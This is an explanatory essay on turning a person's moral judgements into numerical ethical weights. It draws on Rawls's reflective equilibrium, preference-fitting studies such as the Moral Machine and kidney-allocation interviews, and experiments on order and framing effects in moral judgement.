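# Extrapolating a Person's Moral Judgements into an Idealised Ethical Weighting

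## What it means to extrapolate a person's moral judgements

Most people feel that some acts and outcomes are better than others, even before they have a theory of why. Extrapolating those judgements means inferring what the same person would judge if she knew more, had thought for longer or had shed some of her biases. Turning them into an ethical weighting means putting a number on how much each morally relevant consideration counts, so that anyone could calculate which of two options is better by her standards. The project belongs partly to ethics and partly to metaethics, the branch of philosophy about what moral judgements refer to and what, if anything, makes them true. Much of the modern discussion goes back to the American political philosopher John Rawls, who in 1951 proposed a way of getting from people's moral judgements to principles that would reproduce them.

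### From felt judgements to numbers

Extrapolation starts from a person's felt judgements, her immediate sense that an act or outcome is right or wrong, or better or worse than another, before she applies any theory. Someone who sees a man kick a dog and thinks "that's wrong" has made a felt judgement. Philosophers often call these judgements intuitions. In *Reflective Equilibrium*, Rettig (2017) takes ethical intuitions to be non-inferential beliefs, meaning that a person does not reach them by reasoning from other beliefs.

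Some felt judgements deserve more trust than others. Rawls (1999), in *A Theory of Justice*, sets aside those that people make hesitantly, while upset or frightened, or when they stand to gain from the answer. He calls the rest considered judgements, which a person makes when she has the ability, opportunity and desire to get the matter right. His earlier paper, *Outline of a Decision Procedure for Ethics* (1951), set a stricter test with seven conditions. One excluded all hypothetical cases. Another excluded any verdict reached by consciously applying an ethical principle, because Rawls wanted to use the judgements to test principles, and a judgement derived from a principle is not an independent test of it.

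Not everyone accepts the filter, because discarding a person's hesitant judgements may distort a description of her moral outlook. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* gives the case of a person with far-right commitments who also feels, without much confidence, some attraction to equality and liberty. A confidence test would discard that attraction, which further reflection might have built on, and keep the far-right commitments.

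Now take an invented person, Ana, who makes two judgements about pain:

- Relieving one severe pain matters as much as relieving 10 moderate ones.
- Relieving one moderate pain matters as much as relieving 10 mild ones.

Let a mild pain count for 1. The second judgement then puts a moderate pain at 10, and the first puts a severe pain at 10 × 10 = 100. These numbers are a moral weighting: a set of numbers for how much each morally relevant consideration counts, from which one can rank options by calculation. If an option relieves *s* severe, *m* moderate and *l* mild pains, its score is 100*s* + 10*m* + *l*. (The formula also assumes that pains simply add up, which Ana has not actually said.)

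One reason for Ana to use numbers instead of just listing her judgements is that the list won't cover every case. Suppose a clinic can afford only one of two programmes. The first would relieve 3 severe pains. The second would relieve 1 severe, 15 moderate and 40 mild ones. Ana may have no feeling about which is better, but her weights give 300 for the first and 290 for the second. She can also use the weights to see how close the choice is. If a severe pain counted for less than 95, with the other weights unchanged, the second programme would score higher.

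Rawls compares moral capacity to a native speaker's sense of grammar. Speakers can tell well-formed sentences from ill-formed ones across a practically unlimited range. A list of approved sentences would not capture that ability, so a linguist looks for principles that make the same distinctions. Rawls thinks people are likewise ready to make a potentially infinite number of moral judgements, and that describing this capacity requires principles which, together with a person's beliefs about the circumstances, would lead her to the judgements she makes. He expected that a correct account might eventually need "fairly sophisticated mathematics". Such principles could take the form of weights, but Rawls chose a different form for justice, putting liberty strictly ahead of economic considerations instead of trading one off against the other.

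The other benefit of a weighting is that it exposes contradictions that could go unnoticed in a list of judgements. Ana's two judgements together imply that one severe pain matters as much as 100 mild ones, though she never said so. If she rejects that implication, she has to give up either one of her two judgements or the assumption that pains add up.

### Improving the judge

So far the weights reflect the judgements Ana actually made, but she may never have been in severe pain, and she may have answered in five seconds at the end of a long day. An idealisation is a specified improvement of the judge or of her judgements, such as more knowledge, more reflection or fewer biases. Suppose that after reading patients' accounts and reflecting overnight, Ana would count one severe pain as equal to 30 moderate ones. Her weights would become 300, 10 and 1, and the clinic's first programme would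 win by 900 to 490 instead of narrowly.

Extrapolation is the inference from the actual Ana to the judgements of that improved Ana. It is easily confused with choosing which improvements to imagine. The difference matters because the improved Ana usually can't be interviewed, so someone has to estimate how those improvements would change her answers. Either the choice or the estimate can be wrong while the other is right.

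Extrapolations also differ in how much improvement they allow. Rawls thought that the best account of a person's sense of justice fits her judgements in reflective equilibrium, the state she reaches by revising her judgements and principles in light of each other until they agree. He distinguished a modest version from an ambitious one. In the modest version, she considers only principles that roughly match what she already thinks, and corrects a few irregularities. In the ambitious version, she considers every principle she might plausibly accept, along with all the relevant philosophical arguments, and her outlook may change radically. Rawls cared about the ambitious version, but doubted that anyone could complete it.

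The modest version yields weights that Ana would recognise as her own. The ambitious version might yield weights that she would find strange or even repugnant today, and we could then fairly ask in what sense they are still hers.

### Describing an outlook and deciding what to think

Someone might want to extrapolate a person's moral judgements for either of two quite different purposes, which T. M. Scanlon distinguished in the case of reflective equilibrium. *Practical Equilibrium* (Eggleston, 2010) sets out his distinction. On the descriptive interpretation, reflective equilibrium characterises the conception of justice or morality that a certain person or group holds. On the deliberative interpretation, it is a way of working out what to believe about justice or morality. Scanlon treats the deliberative interpretation as primary.

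The descriptive aim of a weighting is to capture Ana's moral outlook. A weighting achieves this if its numbers match her judgements, including those on cases that weren't used to set the numbers. The normative aim is to find out how Ana *ought* to weigh pains. A weighting can achieve the first aim without achieving the second. Suppose Ana consistently gives half weight to the pain of foreigners. A formula with a factor of 0.5 for foreigners would then predict her verdicts perfectly. This would be excellent evidence of how Ana weighs pains, but it wouldn't be evidence that a foreigner's pain matters half as much.

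Critics of reflective equilibrium have made the same point with more extreme cases. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses someone who judges that killing at random is morally required. The usual definition of a considered judgement doesn't exclude this one, since a person can be calm, disinterested, well informed and confident while believing something monstrous. The philosopher Richard Brandt objected more generally that nobody has given a reason to think that how strongly a person initially believes a moral claim corresponds to how credible the claim is.

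In *Outline of a Decision Procedure for Ethics* (1951), Rawls called the step of describing moral judgements "explication". An explication is a set of principles that would lead a competent person, applying them intelligently and consistently, to the same verdict in each case that competent judges had reached without them. He described this as an empirical inquiry. The only way to show that an explication fails is to find a considered judgement that it contradicts or does not cover.

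Rawls treated whether the principles are *justifiable* as a separate question, and he gave four grounds for thinking they are. The first is the successful explication itself. The principles should also win acceptance from competent judges after open discussion, and should help to settle disputed and new cases in a way that nearly all of those judges find reasonable. Lastly, they should sometimes override judgements that conflict with them. Rawls's example is that people often blame others for traits that those others could not have changed by choice. When someone points out the conflict with the rule that nobody deserves blame for such traits, they frequently keep the rule and withdraw the blame, whereas a purely descriptive project would have to count the conflict as an error in the rule.

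Idealisation plausibly narrows the gap. Defenders of reflective equilibrium reply to Brandt that reflection justifies the resulting views, whatever the starting point, and that someone whose moral views fit together after wide reflection has a more credible position than someone with a few untested and conflicting opinions. That seems right, but Scanlon himself, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, holds that we can accept that a person is well informed and has searched conscientiously for equilibrium without accepting that she is justified in the principles she reaches. An accurate forecast of what a better-informed Ana would judge is still only a claim about Ana's judgements, and we need another premise to infer what she ought to judge.

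### What the result would be

The form that premise can take depends on one's metaethics. A moral realist holds that there are moral facts that don't depend on what anyone thinks. For her, Ana's idealised weighting is at best evidence about how much pains really matter, and it could be wrong even after every improvement anyone can name. An anti-realist denies that there are such facts, and will typically take the weighting as an orderly statement of what Ana values. On this view, Ana can still be mistaken about what she values, and may care a great deal about getting it right, but there is no further moral fact for the numbers to match. A constructivist thinks that the right kind of idealised procedure determines what is true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructivism in metaethics* (2017) defines the metaethical form of the view as the claim that, if there are normative truths,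 they are not fixed by facts independent of what rational agents would agree to under specified conditions of choice. If Ana's idealisation meets those conditions, its output is the correct answer, so the constructivist, unlike the realist, needs no further argument for the premise.

Constructivism has a difficulty of its own, because its verdicts depend on whose standpoint counts and under which conditions. On Sharon Street's version, a normative claim is true when it follows from within "the practical point of view". Schwartz and Velasco (2019) ask whether this is the particular person's point of view or that of agents in general. They argue that on either reading even a mundane claim, such as that some woman has reason to buy a calculator, fails to follow. The same choice arises for weightings. If Ana's own standpoint counts, 300, 10 and 1 could be correct for Ana and incorrect for her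 neighbour. If the standpoint is that of any agent, her numbers need a basis that other agents share. Philosophers also disagree about how to classify constructivism, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Some treat it as a kind of anti-realism, so the three positions are less distinct than their labels suggest.

The work can start before these metaethical questions are settled. Eggleston points out that reflective equilibrium presupposes little more than that people sincerely hold moral judgements, and Rawls was willing to call it "a kind of psychology". One can fit Ana's weights and estimate how they would shift without deciding what they are weights *of*. The questions need answers once someone proposes to act on the weights, or to tell Ana that she is wrong.

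### One person's reflection and many people's

All three readings assume that there is one result to interpret, but there may be several or none. Reflection converges within a person if she reaches the same result whatever route she takes, and between people if they all reach the same result. Rawls raised both issues but settled neither. He wondered whether an equilibrium exists for a single person, whether it is unique, and whether it depends on her initial judgements or the course of her reflection. He declined to ask whether one person's principles match another's, and assumed that they are roughly the same or divide along a few familiar lines.

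Whether one person would always reach the same weighting on reflection is a separate question from whether two people would reach the same one. Suppose that Ana arrives at 300, 10 and 1 whatever she reads and in whatever order, while her friend Ben just as reliably arrives at 20, 5 and 1. Each of them has a definite idealised weighting, and the two weightings conflict. Now suppose instead that Ana reaches 300, 10 and 1 if she hears the patients' accounts before the philosophical arguments, and 50, 10 and 1 if she hears them afterwards. Then she has a range of idealised weightings rather than a single one, and there is no clear answer to whether Ben agrees with her. Even if Ben had the same range, the two of them could still reach different weightings on any given occasion.

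Critics of reflective equilibrium worry about relativism if Ana and Ben reach different end points, since the justification then seems to hold only relative to the person reflecting. If Ana's own reflection could reach several end points, they worry that her result is arbitrary. A moral realist can accept either possibility, because the moral facts might be the same wherever people's reflection leads, but she then has to admit that reflection is a less reliable guide to them. Someone who thinks that Ana's reflection *makes* the answer true has more difficulty, at least with the second possibility, because several end points would mean several answers or none. Proposals that combine many people's extrapolated wishes, such as Eliezer Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition (2004), face both problems.

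A definition of considered judgements can easily build in agreement between people without anyone noticing. *Outline of a Decision Procedure for Ethics* sets seven conditions for a considered judgement, one of which is that it be stable across competent judges. If a third of them decide a kind of case one way, a third decide it the other way and the rest cannot say, none of those verdicts counts. Rawls's reason was that it seems unreasonable to be confident in a verdict that competent people dispute. But principles fitted only to judgements that meet this condition cannot be evidence that people agree, because the condition has already excluded the disagreements. The definition in *A Theory of Justice* has no such condition, and there Rawls suggests starting with one person. Nobody can know how people's moral conceptions differ, or whether they do, without a better account of how even one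 of them is structured, he argues, so a good characterisation of a single educated person's sense of justice would be a beginning.

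## Fitting numerical weights to moral judgements

A researcher can put numbers on a person's moral outlook in two main ways. He can ask her directly how much of one thing matters as much as a given amount of another. Or he can have her choose between pairs of options, then fit a statistical model to find the weights that best account for her choices.

### Asking for exchange rates

Ana's two judgements about pain are answers to direct trade-off questions. Health economists use a version of this method called the person trade-off. The respondent compares preventing 100 deaths with curing some number of people of blindness, and the interviewer raises or lowers that number until the respondent finds the two equally good. If the final number is 400, she values curing one person of blindness a quarter (100/400) as much as preventing one death. Asking the same question about deafness or chronic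 back pain puts those conditions on the same scale.

Trade-off questions can also set goods against bads. For example, if 100 people in a world would suffer terribly and everyone else would lead a wonderful life, how many wonderful lives would make that world worth creating? Someone who answers 10,000 gives one terrible life as much weight as 100 wonderful ones, while someone who answers 200 gives it as much weight as two. If someone answers that no number would be enough, no finite weight can represent their judgement.

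These ratios apply only to the kinds of goods and bads the question asks about. A man might refuse a minute of torture in return for ten happy years, yet accept a lonely month in return for one good weekend. An interviewer who asked only about torture would conclude that he cares overwhelmingly about avoiding bad things, while one who asked only about loneliness would conclude nearly the opposite. He may have no general ratio of bads to goods, even if he has one for torture and happy years. Wording may matter too, since creating a happy population and preserving an existing one can seem like different acts.

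Direct questions are attractive because each answer gives a ratio straight away, but the respondent may not have a ratio to give. For *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 members of the US public about who should receive a donated kidney. Many said that giving each consideration a weight and comparing the totals was the closest match to how they decided. But when the interviewers followed up on the weights, these participants could only say which considerations counted for more.

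### Inferring weights from choices

Choosing between two patients is easier than naming a ratio, so most recent studies ask for choices and leave the numbers to a model. The usual model is additive, like Ana's formula for pains, but with any list of features in place of the three kinds of pain:

V(A) = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₙaₙ

Here a₁ to aₙ are the features of option A, and w₁ to wₙ are the person's weights, which can be negative. *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?* (2023) gives the example of two people judging car crashes. They disagree about whom to sacrifice because one puts a positive weight on the victims being pedestrians and the other a negative weight. Both put a negative weight on the number of deaths, so they agree that fewer deaths are better.

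Suppose Ana's weights for allocating kidneys are 0.1 per year of life gained, 0.5 per dependent and 0.2 per year on the waiting list. Patient A would gain 15 years, has one dependent and has waited 2 years, for a score of 1.5 + 0.5 + 0.4 = 2.4. Patient B would gain 10 years, has no dependents and has also waited 2 years, for a score of 1.4.

Real people don't choose the higher-scoring option every time, so the model needs a second part that turns scores into probabilities. The most common choice is the logistic formula:

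P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(V(A) − V(B))))

The difference between the two patients is 1, and exp(−1) is about 0.37, so the probability that Ana chooses patient A is 1/1.37, or about 73%. A difference of 0 gives 50%, a difference of 2 gives 88% and a difference of 3 gives 95%. The formula can also recover the difference from someone's choices. If they choose A over B 73% of the time, the odds are 0.73/0.27, and the natural logarithm of the odds gives a difference of about 1. To fit the weights, a computer searches for the set that makes the person's actual choices most probable.

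The weights are measured relative to the person's own inconsistency, so only the ratios between them can be compared across people. If Ben cares about exactly the same things as Ana but answers while distracted and picks patient A only 62% of the time, his difference comes out at about 0.5, and all his weights will be half of hers. The ratios between his weights still match hers, so the smaller numbers don't mean he cares half as much about dependents. If someone never wavers, the fit keeps improving as the weights grow, so there is no best finite set.

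### When preferences have a utility function

Both methods assume that the person has preferences that a set of numbers could represent. In the 1940s, the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern worked out what her preferences would have to be like. Their theorem is about lotteries, meaning options that lead to various outcomes with known probabilities (a certain outcome is a lottery with only one ticket). It has four conditions:

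- Completeness: given any two lotteries, she prefers one of them or finds them equally good.
- Transitivity: if she finds A at least as good as B, and B at least as good as C, she finds A at least as good as C.
- Continuity: if she prefers A to B and B to C, there is some gamble between A and C that she finds exactly as good as B.
- Independence: if she prefers A to B, she also prefers a gamble that gives A or C to a gamble that gives B or C with the same probabilities.

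A utility function can assign one number to each outcome so that she always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility if and only if her preferences meet all four conditions.

The function is unique up to scale and zero point, so one can multiply all the utilities by the same positive number, and add the same constant to all of them, without changing any preference. Temperature works the same way, since Celsius and Fahrenheit put zero in different places and use degrees of different sizes. Suppose three outcomes have utilities of 0, 0.25 and 1. Multiplying by 100 and adding 50 gives 50, 75 and 150. The best outcome has four times the utility of the middle one on the first scale but only twice on the second, so "four times as good" has no meaning here. On both scales, though, the middle outcome lies a quarter of the way from the worst to the best, which means that she finds it exactly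 as good as a 25% chance of the best outcome and a 75% chance of the worst. Ratios between Ana's pain weights of 100, 10 and 1 are meaningful, because the absence of pain is a natural zero.

Some ordinary moral views violate the conditions. A person who says that no number of wonderful lives could justify 100 terrible ones may be violating continuity, and so may someone with an absolute prohibition. If Ana thinks it is never permissible to convict an innocent person, whatever the benefits, she has to reject even a one-in-a-billion chance of doing so. Any working court runs a greater risk. If she accepts courts anyway, her prohibition may be a very large finite weight, but if she would reject them, no finite weight can represent her view.

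A preference for fairness can violate independence, as the economist Peter Diamond pointed out. Two patients need the same kidney equally badly, and Ana thinks that giving it to either would be equally good, but she would still prefer to toss a coin. Independence implies that the toss is only as good as giving the kidney to the first patient, because it mixes two outcomes that she ranks equally. No utility function over who gets the kidney can give the toss a higher expected utility than choosing either patient directly.

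Duties raise a further problem, since they concern who does what as well as what happens. Most people who think it wrong to kill also think you shouldn't kill one person to stop somebody else from killing five. A large negative weight on killings gives the wrong answer here, because five killings are worse than one. The weight has to go on killings *by the person choosing*, so the description of an outcome has to include how it came about. The same approach solves the coin toss problem, by treating "gets the kidney after a fair draw" as a separate outcome.

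Philosophers disagree about whether this is a harmless redescription, but it does make it harder to learn a person's values from her choices. If we may add any feature we like to the outcomes, we can find a utility function for almost any behaviour, so we learn very little about how she thinks from the fact that one exists. Keswani and colleagues met this problem in their interviews. The expected-utility framework fitted participants who favoured patients with more to gain or in more urgent need, but it fitted badly those who wanted to penalise past irresponsibility or to avoid treating patients unfairly. Some of the latter treated fairness as a constraint, while others used the doubtful features only to break ties.

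### Crash dilemmas and kidney patients

The best-known attempt to collect moral choices on a large scale is the Moral Machine, a website that showed visitors a self-driving car with failed brakes and asked whom it should kill. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza et al., 2018) reports 39.61 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. Each session had 13 accidents, each with two possible outcomes. The accidents varied in nine factors, including whether the victims were human, their number and age, and whether they were crossing legally.

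The three strongest preferences were for sparing humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the elderly. The probability of being spared was 0.49 higher for young characters than for old ones, so respondents spared the young about 74.5% of the time when the choice was between young and elderly people. The logistic formula would turn that into a weighted difference of about 1.1. But this figure pools all respondents. It could arise because everyone leans moderately towards the young, or because three-quarters of people always spare the young and the other quarter always spare the elderly. In the second case, a difference of 1.1 would not match any individual's preferences.

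The strength of a preference also does not settle whether to act on it. Awad and colleagues contrast their result on age with the rules a German ethics commission proposed for self-driving cars in 2017, which prohibit any distinction based on personal features such as age.

*A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (Noothigattu, Gaikwad et al., 2017) used an earlier portion of the same data, 18,254,285 choices from 1,303,778 people, to fit separate weights for each person. Its model was also additive, but used the normal curve instead of the logistic formula, so a difference of 1 between two options' scores corresponds to choosing the preferred option 84% of the time instead of 73%. Weights from two studies are therefore comparable only if the studies used the same formula. The paper then averaged everyone's weights so that a car could pick the option with the highest average score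 in a split second.

The individual weightings were poorly supported, because the model fitted 23 weights per person, one for each feature, from an average of only about 14 choices. Noothigattu and colleagues tested the method on 20 simulated voters whose true weights they knew, using only 10 features. With 30 choices per voter, the fitted weights gave the same collective winner as the true ones in 84.3% of dilemmas, and with 100 choices in 92.4%. They couldn't repeat this check on the real voters, whose true weights are unknown. The paper also reports 98.2% agreement in dilemmas with two options. This figure compares the averaged weights with a vote among the fitted individual models, so it shows that averaging loses little but doesn't measure whether the individual models were right.

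Other work has done better. The same paper mentions a project with a food charity in Pittsburgh, where many participants made up to 100 choices each about which organisations should receive donations. The fitted models predicted their choices with roughly 90% accuracy. It also mentions that Kim and colleagues improved the predictions for the Moral Machine by assuming that people's weights come from a common distribution, so that each person's answers help to estimate everyone else's weights. However, *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles* (2019) notes that Kim and colleagues also assumed that respondents made their decisions in a utilitarian way. A model built on that assumption will produce utilities for each type of victim whether or not anyone was thinking in those terms.

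The early work on kidneys makes a different mistake. Freedman and colleagues asked 289 online workers to choose between eight simplified types of patient, and gave each type a weight based on how often people preferred it. People would choose a type with a weight of 9 over a type with a weight of 1 in 90% of cases. When several ways of matching donors to patients saved the same number of people, an algorithm chose the one with the highest total weight. Noothigattu and colleagues object that choosing a young patient over an old one 90% of the time doesn't mean the young patient is worth nine times as much.

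For example, suppose three types of patient have weights of 9, 4 and 1. One plan saves a 9 and a 1, and another saves two 4s. The totals are 10 and 8, which favours the first plan. But the scores in the logistic formula are the logarithms of these weights, about 2.2, 1.4 and 0. Adding those gives totals of 2.2 and 2.8, which favours the second plan. Both scales predict every choice between two single patients equally well, so to learn which plan the person prefers, we would have to ask her about the plans rather than ask more questions about single patients.

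### The same choices for different reasons

The kidney interviews give good reason to doubt that a model that predicts someone's choices well also captures what she values. Keswani and colleagues described patients by six features: years of life gained, number of dependents, weight, working hours after the transplant, years on the waiting list and past serious crimes. Each participant made three choices and explained them aloud. In the third comparison, one patient had a dependent and would gain 10 years, while the other had no dependents and would gain 20. Twelve of the 20 participants chose the first patient, but not all for the same reason, and a record of their choices alone would not show the difference. One chose that patient because 10 years would be long enough for a child to grow up. Another thought that the pros and cons cancelled out, and went with whoever had waited longer.

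More choices could separate these two people, such as one between a parent who has just joined the list and a childless patient who has waited for years. People who care about the same feature for different reasons are much harder to separate. Participants gave three reasons for counting time on the waiting list: it indicates how urgently the patient needs a kidney, it measures how long they have suffered on dialysis, and it is fair that those who have waited longest go first. All three reasons could produce the same weight per year of waiting.

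The difference between those reasons matters a great deal for extrapolation. Suppose a new kind of dialysis makes waiting safe and painless. The people who cared about urgency or suffering should now give waiting time little or no weight, while the person who cared about fairness should give it as much as before. Because their fitted weights were identical, we would need to know their reasons to predict who would change her mind.

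The interviewers told participants that patients on dialysis live for 5 to 10 years on average, and some participants then counted waiting time only once it reached that range. These participants would presumably have used a different threshold if the interviewers had given a different figure, but an additive model fitted to their answers would contain only a weight per year of waiting.

Thresholds like this one are also a problem for the additive formula itself. Half the participants used thresholds or otherwise transformed a feature before weighing it. One said that the suffering is enormous whether one child or two lose a parent, so she treated having dependents as yes-or-no. An additive model with a weight per dependent counts a second child as much as the first. For other participants, the importance of one feature depended on another. For example, dependents counted only if they were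 young.

A modeller can address these problems and still use numerical weights by adding features such as "has any dependents" or "has dependents and is under 40". But he has to know which features to add, and the number of weights grows quickly. Six features have 15 possible pairs, so allowing for every pair raises the number of weights from 6 to 21. A flexible enough model would eventually predict the choices, but it would need far more answers. Keswani and colleagues also argue that such a model would process the information so differently from a person that accurate predictions wouldn't show that it had captured the person's reasons.

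One might instead start from the reasons and check which of them the choices fit. *Normative uncertainty and societal preferences* does this for the 51,122 Moral Machine respondents who answered all 13 dilemmas, counting how often each person's choices followed or went against the principles of several ethical theories. This makes the candidate reasons explicit, but it doesn't remove the ambiguity, because a single choice can follow more than one principle. For example, sparing three legally crossing pedestrians instead of one passenger fits both a principle of saving more lives and a principle of protecting people who obey the law.

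### Values that no single choice can show

Pairwise choices don't capture some values at all. *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (Flanigan and Si, 2026) starts from the observation that people can care about how a rule behaves across many cases. An egalitarian, for example, wants to avoid a pattern in which someone keeps losing out, and a single case can't show that pattern.

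Their main example has two recipients and two identical goods, which a rule hands out one at a time. Suppose one recipient is the respondent's brother and the other is a stranger. The respondent is mostly egalitarian and wants each to get one good, but she also slightly prefers family. A researcher asks her who should get the first good. If her brother will get the second, equality favours the stranger, and if the stranger will get the second, equality favours her brother. She isn't told which, so the two considerations cancel and her slight preference for family decides her answer. She gives the same answer about the second good, so the model represents her as wanting her brother to have both goods.

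If her weights are 0.9 on equality and 0.1 on family, the rule she favours, which gives one good to each, scores 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.95. The rule the model recommends, which gives both to her brother, scores 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.10. Yet the model perfectly predicts how often she will give each answer to every question the researcher could ask about a single good. Flanigan and Si prove that no better statistical method would help. When the two sides cancel exactly, as they do here, people with quite different weights on equality give the same pattern of answers, apart from how noisy the answers are.

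Even an inexact cancellation can cause trouble. In another of their examples, a person wants one recipient to get slightly more than half of the goods over time. Giving him this good when the other is going elsewhere is slightly better than the reverse, so each question, taken alone, favours him. A standard model then recommends giving him everything, although an even split comes far closer to what she wants.

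These are constructed cases, and they depend on how people fill in what the question leaves out. A respondent might assume that the other good is going to the stranger, and answer accordingly. But the value at issue is not unusual. Several of the kidney participants worried about treating groups of patients unfairly, which is at least partly a worry about what happens across many allocations. The natural remedy is to ask people about whole rules, or to have them state their priorities first and use their choices only to estimate the weights. Flanigan and Si propose the second approach but have not yet worked it out in full.

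### Forced answers and coherent ones

Most pairwise studies also require an answer. When Flanigan and Si reviewed the transcripts of the 20 kidney interviews, they found signs of indecision in 18, such as going back and forth, hedging or saying that the choice was too hard. If the interviewer insists, a torn person has to choose, and the model will treat that choice as a considered preference. A separate difficulty is that people change their answers when they face the same question again later.

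The paper uses simulations to test how much damage this does. The artificial respondents had known weights on five features. When they were torn or indifferent, some tossed a coin, some went with their single most important consideration, and some chose whichever candidate was more like themselves. The fitted weights were off by 14% to 24% of the largest possible error. But decisions based on the fitted model lost, on average, only 0.5% to 2.6% of the value at stake. In the worst case found, they lost 17% to 39%.

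A model can have substantially wrong weights and still make almost all the right choices. This may not matter to someone who only wants to predict ordinary decisions, but it is a more serious problem for extrapolation, which applies the weights to cases unlike any that have been asked about.

Letting people say that they can't decide seems to help. In one set of simulations, a model that could use such answers reached an error of 0.014 (out of a maximum of 2) after 100 questions, while a model restricted to forced choices was still at 0.16. But the simulated respondents reported their indecision honestly, and real ones might use that option to avoid thinking.

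There is some evidence that people do have stable trade-offs, and that the fitting procedure doesn't just create them. Guzmán and colleagues (2022) gave people a series of dilemmas about a war in which bombing civilians would end the fighting sooner and so save soldiers' lives. Respondents could choose either extreme or something in between, and the numbers of lives at stake varied from one dilemma to the next. Many chose a compromise. Their judgements also tended to satisfy a demanding test of consistency from economics, the generalised axiom of revealed preference. Roughly, it requires that a person's choices never form a cycle, such as favouring one option over a second, the second over a third, and the third over the first. In settings like this, choices that pass the test could have come from maximising some utility function.

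That is good evidence that intuitive trade-offs can be coherent, at least within one kind of dilemma. It doesn't show why people make them, since many utility functions would pass the same test. It also counts against the simplest additive model. Suppose 100 soldiers will die if there is no bombing, and each civilian death saves two of them. If a civilian's death weighs less than twice as much as a soldier's, the additive score is best with as much bombing as possible, and if it weighs more than twice as much, the score is best with no bombing. A compromise is never the only best option. People who consistently choose one must be using weights that change with the numbers, so that each further civilian death counts for more than the last, or each further soldier saved counts for less.

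## Judgements that conflict, shift or ignore numbers

Suppose Ana also judges that relieving one severe pain matters as much as relieving 20 mild ones. Her first two judgements imply that it matters as much as relieving 100. No set of additive weights fits all three judgements, so anyone who wants to derive weights from them has to revise at least one judgement or drop the assumption that the weights add.

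### Repairing Ana's judgements

The crudest way to resolve the conflict is to discard one judgement and compute the weights from the other two. Another is to adjust all three slightly. The table gives the weights each method produces, with a mild pain always weighted 1, and the resulting scores for the clinic's two programmes. The first programme relieves 3 severe pains, and the second relieves 1 severe, 15 moderate and 40 mild pains.

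| Repair | Severe | Moderate | First programme | Second programme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drop "1 severe = 20 mild" | 100 | 10 | 300 | 290 |
| Drop "1 severe = 10 moderate" | 20 | 10 | 60 | 210 |
| Drop "1 moderate = 10 mild" | 20 | 2 | 60 | 90 |
| Compromise | 34.2 | 5.85 | 103 | 162 |

The compromise uses least squares, a standard method for fitting numbers to data that don't quite agree. It makes sense to apply it to the logarithms of the ratios, so that an answer twice as high as it should be counts as the same size of error as one half as high. Write S and M for the natural logarithms of the severe and moderate weights. Ana's judgements require S − M = ln 10, M = ln 10 and S = ln 20, and the method finds the values that minimise

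(S − M − ln 10)² + (M − ln 10)² + (S − ln 20)²

The first two requirements together give S = ln 100, which is ln 5 more than the third allows. The sum of squares is smallest when the three judgements share that discrepancy equally, so each changes by a factor of about 1.71, the cube root of 5. Both 10s fall to 5.85 and the 20 rises to 34.2, which is 5.85 × 5.85.

So the weight of a severe pain varies fivefold with the repair, and one repair favours the first programme while the other three favour the second. Ana's three judgements don't determine which repair to use. Least squares is reasonable if her judgements are equally reliable and their errors are independent, but we can't tell from three answers whether this is so. If her third judgement were twice as precise as the other two, a version of least squares that allows for this would give a severe weight of 23.9. If we minimised the total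 size of the errors instead of the total of their squares, every severe weight from 20 to 100 would do equally well.

Ana could also keep all three judgements and give up the assumption that pains add up. One moderate pain would then matter as much as 10 mild ones, while 10 moderate pains (which equal one severe) would matter only as much as 20 mild ones. This is consistent if each further moderate pain counts for less than the one before. But she would then have no fixed weight per pain, and if the 10 pains belonged to 10 different people, she would have to explain why the tenth person's pain counts for less than the first person's.

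### The order of the questions

Ana gave her three answers under the same conditions, but in experiments, people's answers also depend on which question comes first. The best evidence comes from trolley problems. In the Switch case, a runaway boxcar is about to kill five people, and someone can divert it onto a sidetrack where it will kill one. In the Push case, the only way to save the five is to push a hiker with a heavy backpack into the boxcar's path.

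Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015), in *Philosophers’ biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection*, put such cases to 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. Each respondent rated two cases, in random order, from 1 (extremely morally good) to 7 (extremely morally bad). The average rating for Switch was 3.2 when it came first and 4.2 when it came second, which moved it from the good side of the midpoint to the bad side. The average for Push changed much less, from 5.5 when it came first to 5.2 when it came second. The share of respondents who gave both cases the same rating nearly doubled, from 24% when Switch came first to 45% when Push came first.

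The philosophers showed about the same order effect as everyone else. Those who said they already knew the cases, had a stable opinion or were experts on the topic were no less affected. Among professors specialising in ethics, 26% rated the two cases equally when Switch came first and 56% when it came second, but this comparison included only 99 of them, too few to conclude that ethicists are *more* suggestible. Schwitzgebel and Cushman also told half of all respondents to consider arguments on both sides and made them wait 15 seconds before answering. These people took about twice as long, but the order effect was no smaller. Rawls had much longer reflection in mind, so I would put more weight on the result for philosophers who had known the cases for years.

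Wording mattered even more. In a disaster expected to kill 800 people, the same respondents chose between saving 200 for certain and taking a one-in-four chance of saving all 800. Among philosophers, 32% chose the gamble when the options described how many would be saved, and 79% when they described how many would die. The psychologist David Mandel has suggested that this difference could be rational if people read "200 will be saved" as "at least 200". Schwitzgebel and Cushman reply that experts on framing, who presumably knew that the numbers were meant to be exact, were no less affected.

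Evidence that order also changes people's *principles* is much weaker. Schwitzgebel and Cushman asked about the doctrine of double effect in an earlier experiment, reported in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* (2012). This is the principle that it is worse to harm someone as a means to a good outcome than as a side effect. In that experiment, 62% of philosophers accepted the doctrine after seeing Switch first and 46% after seeing Push first, according to Schwitzgebel's *The Instability of Professional Philosophers' Endorsement* (2012). He took this to show that many philosophers choose principles afterwards to justify verdicts they reached for other reasons. But in the 2015 experiment the figures were 59% and 62%, a difference well within chance and in the opposite direction.

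In a later study, *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, Horvath and Wiegmann (2021) tested philosophers and laypeople for five kinds of bias. Philosophers were less biased on two, including a simple framing in terms of saving or killing, and the groups did not differ significantly on the other three.

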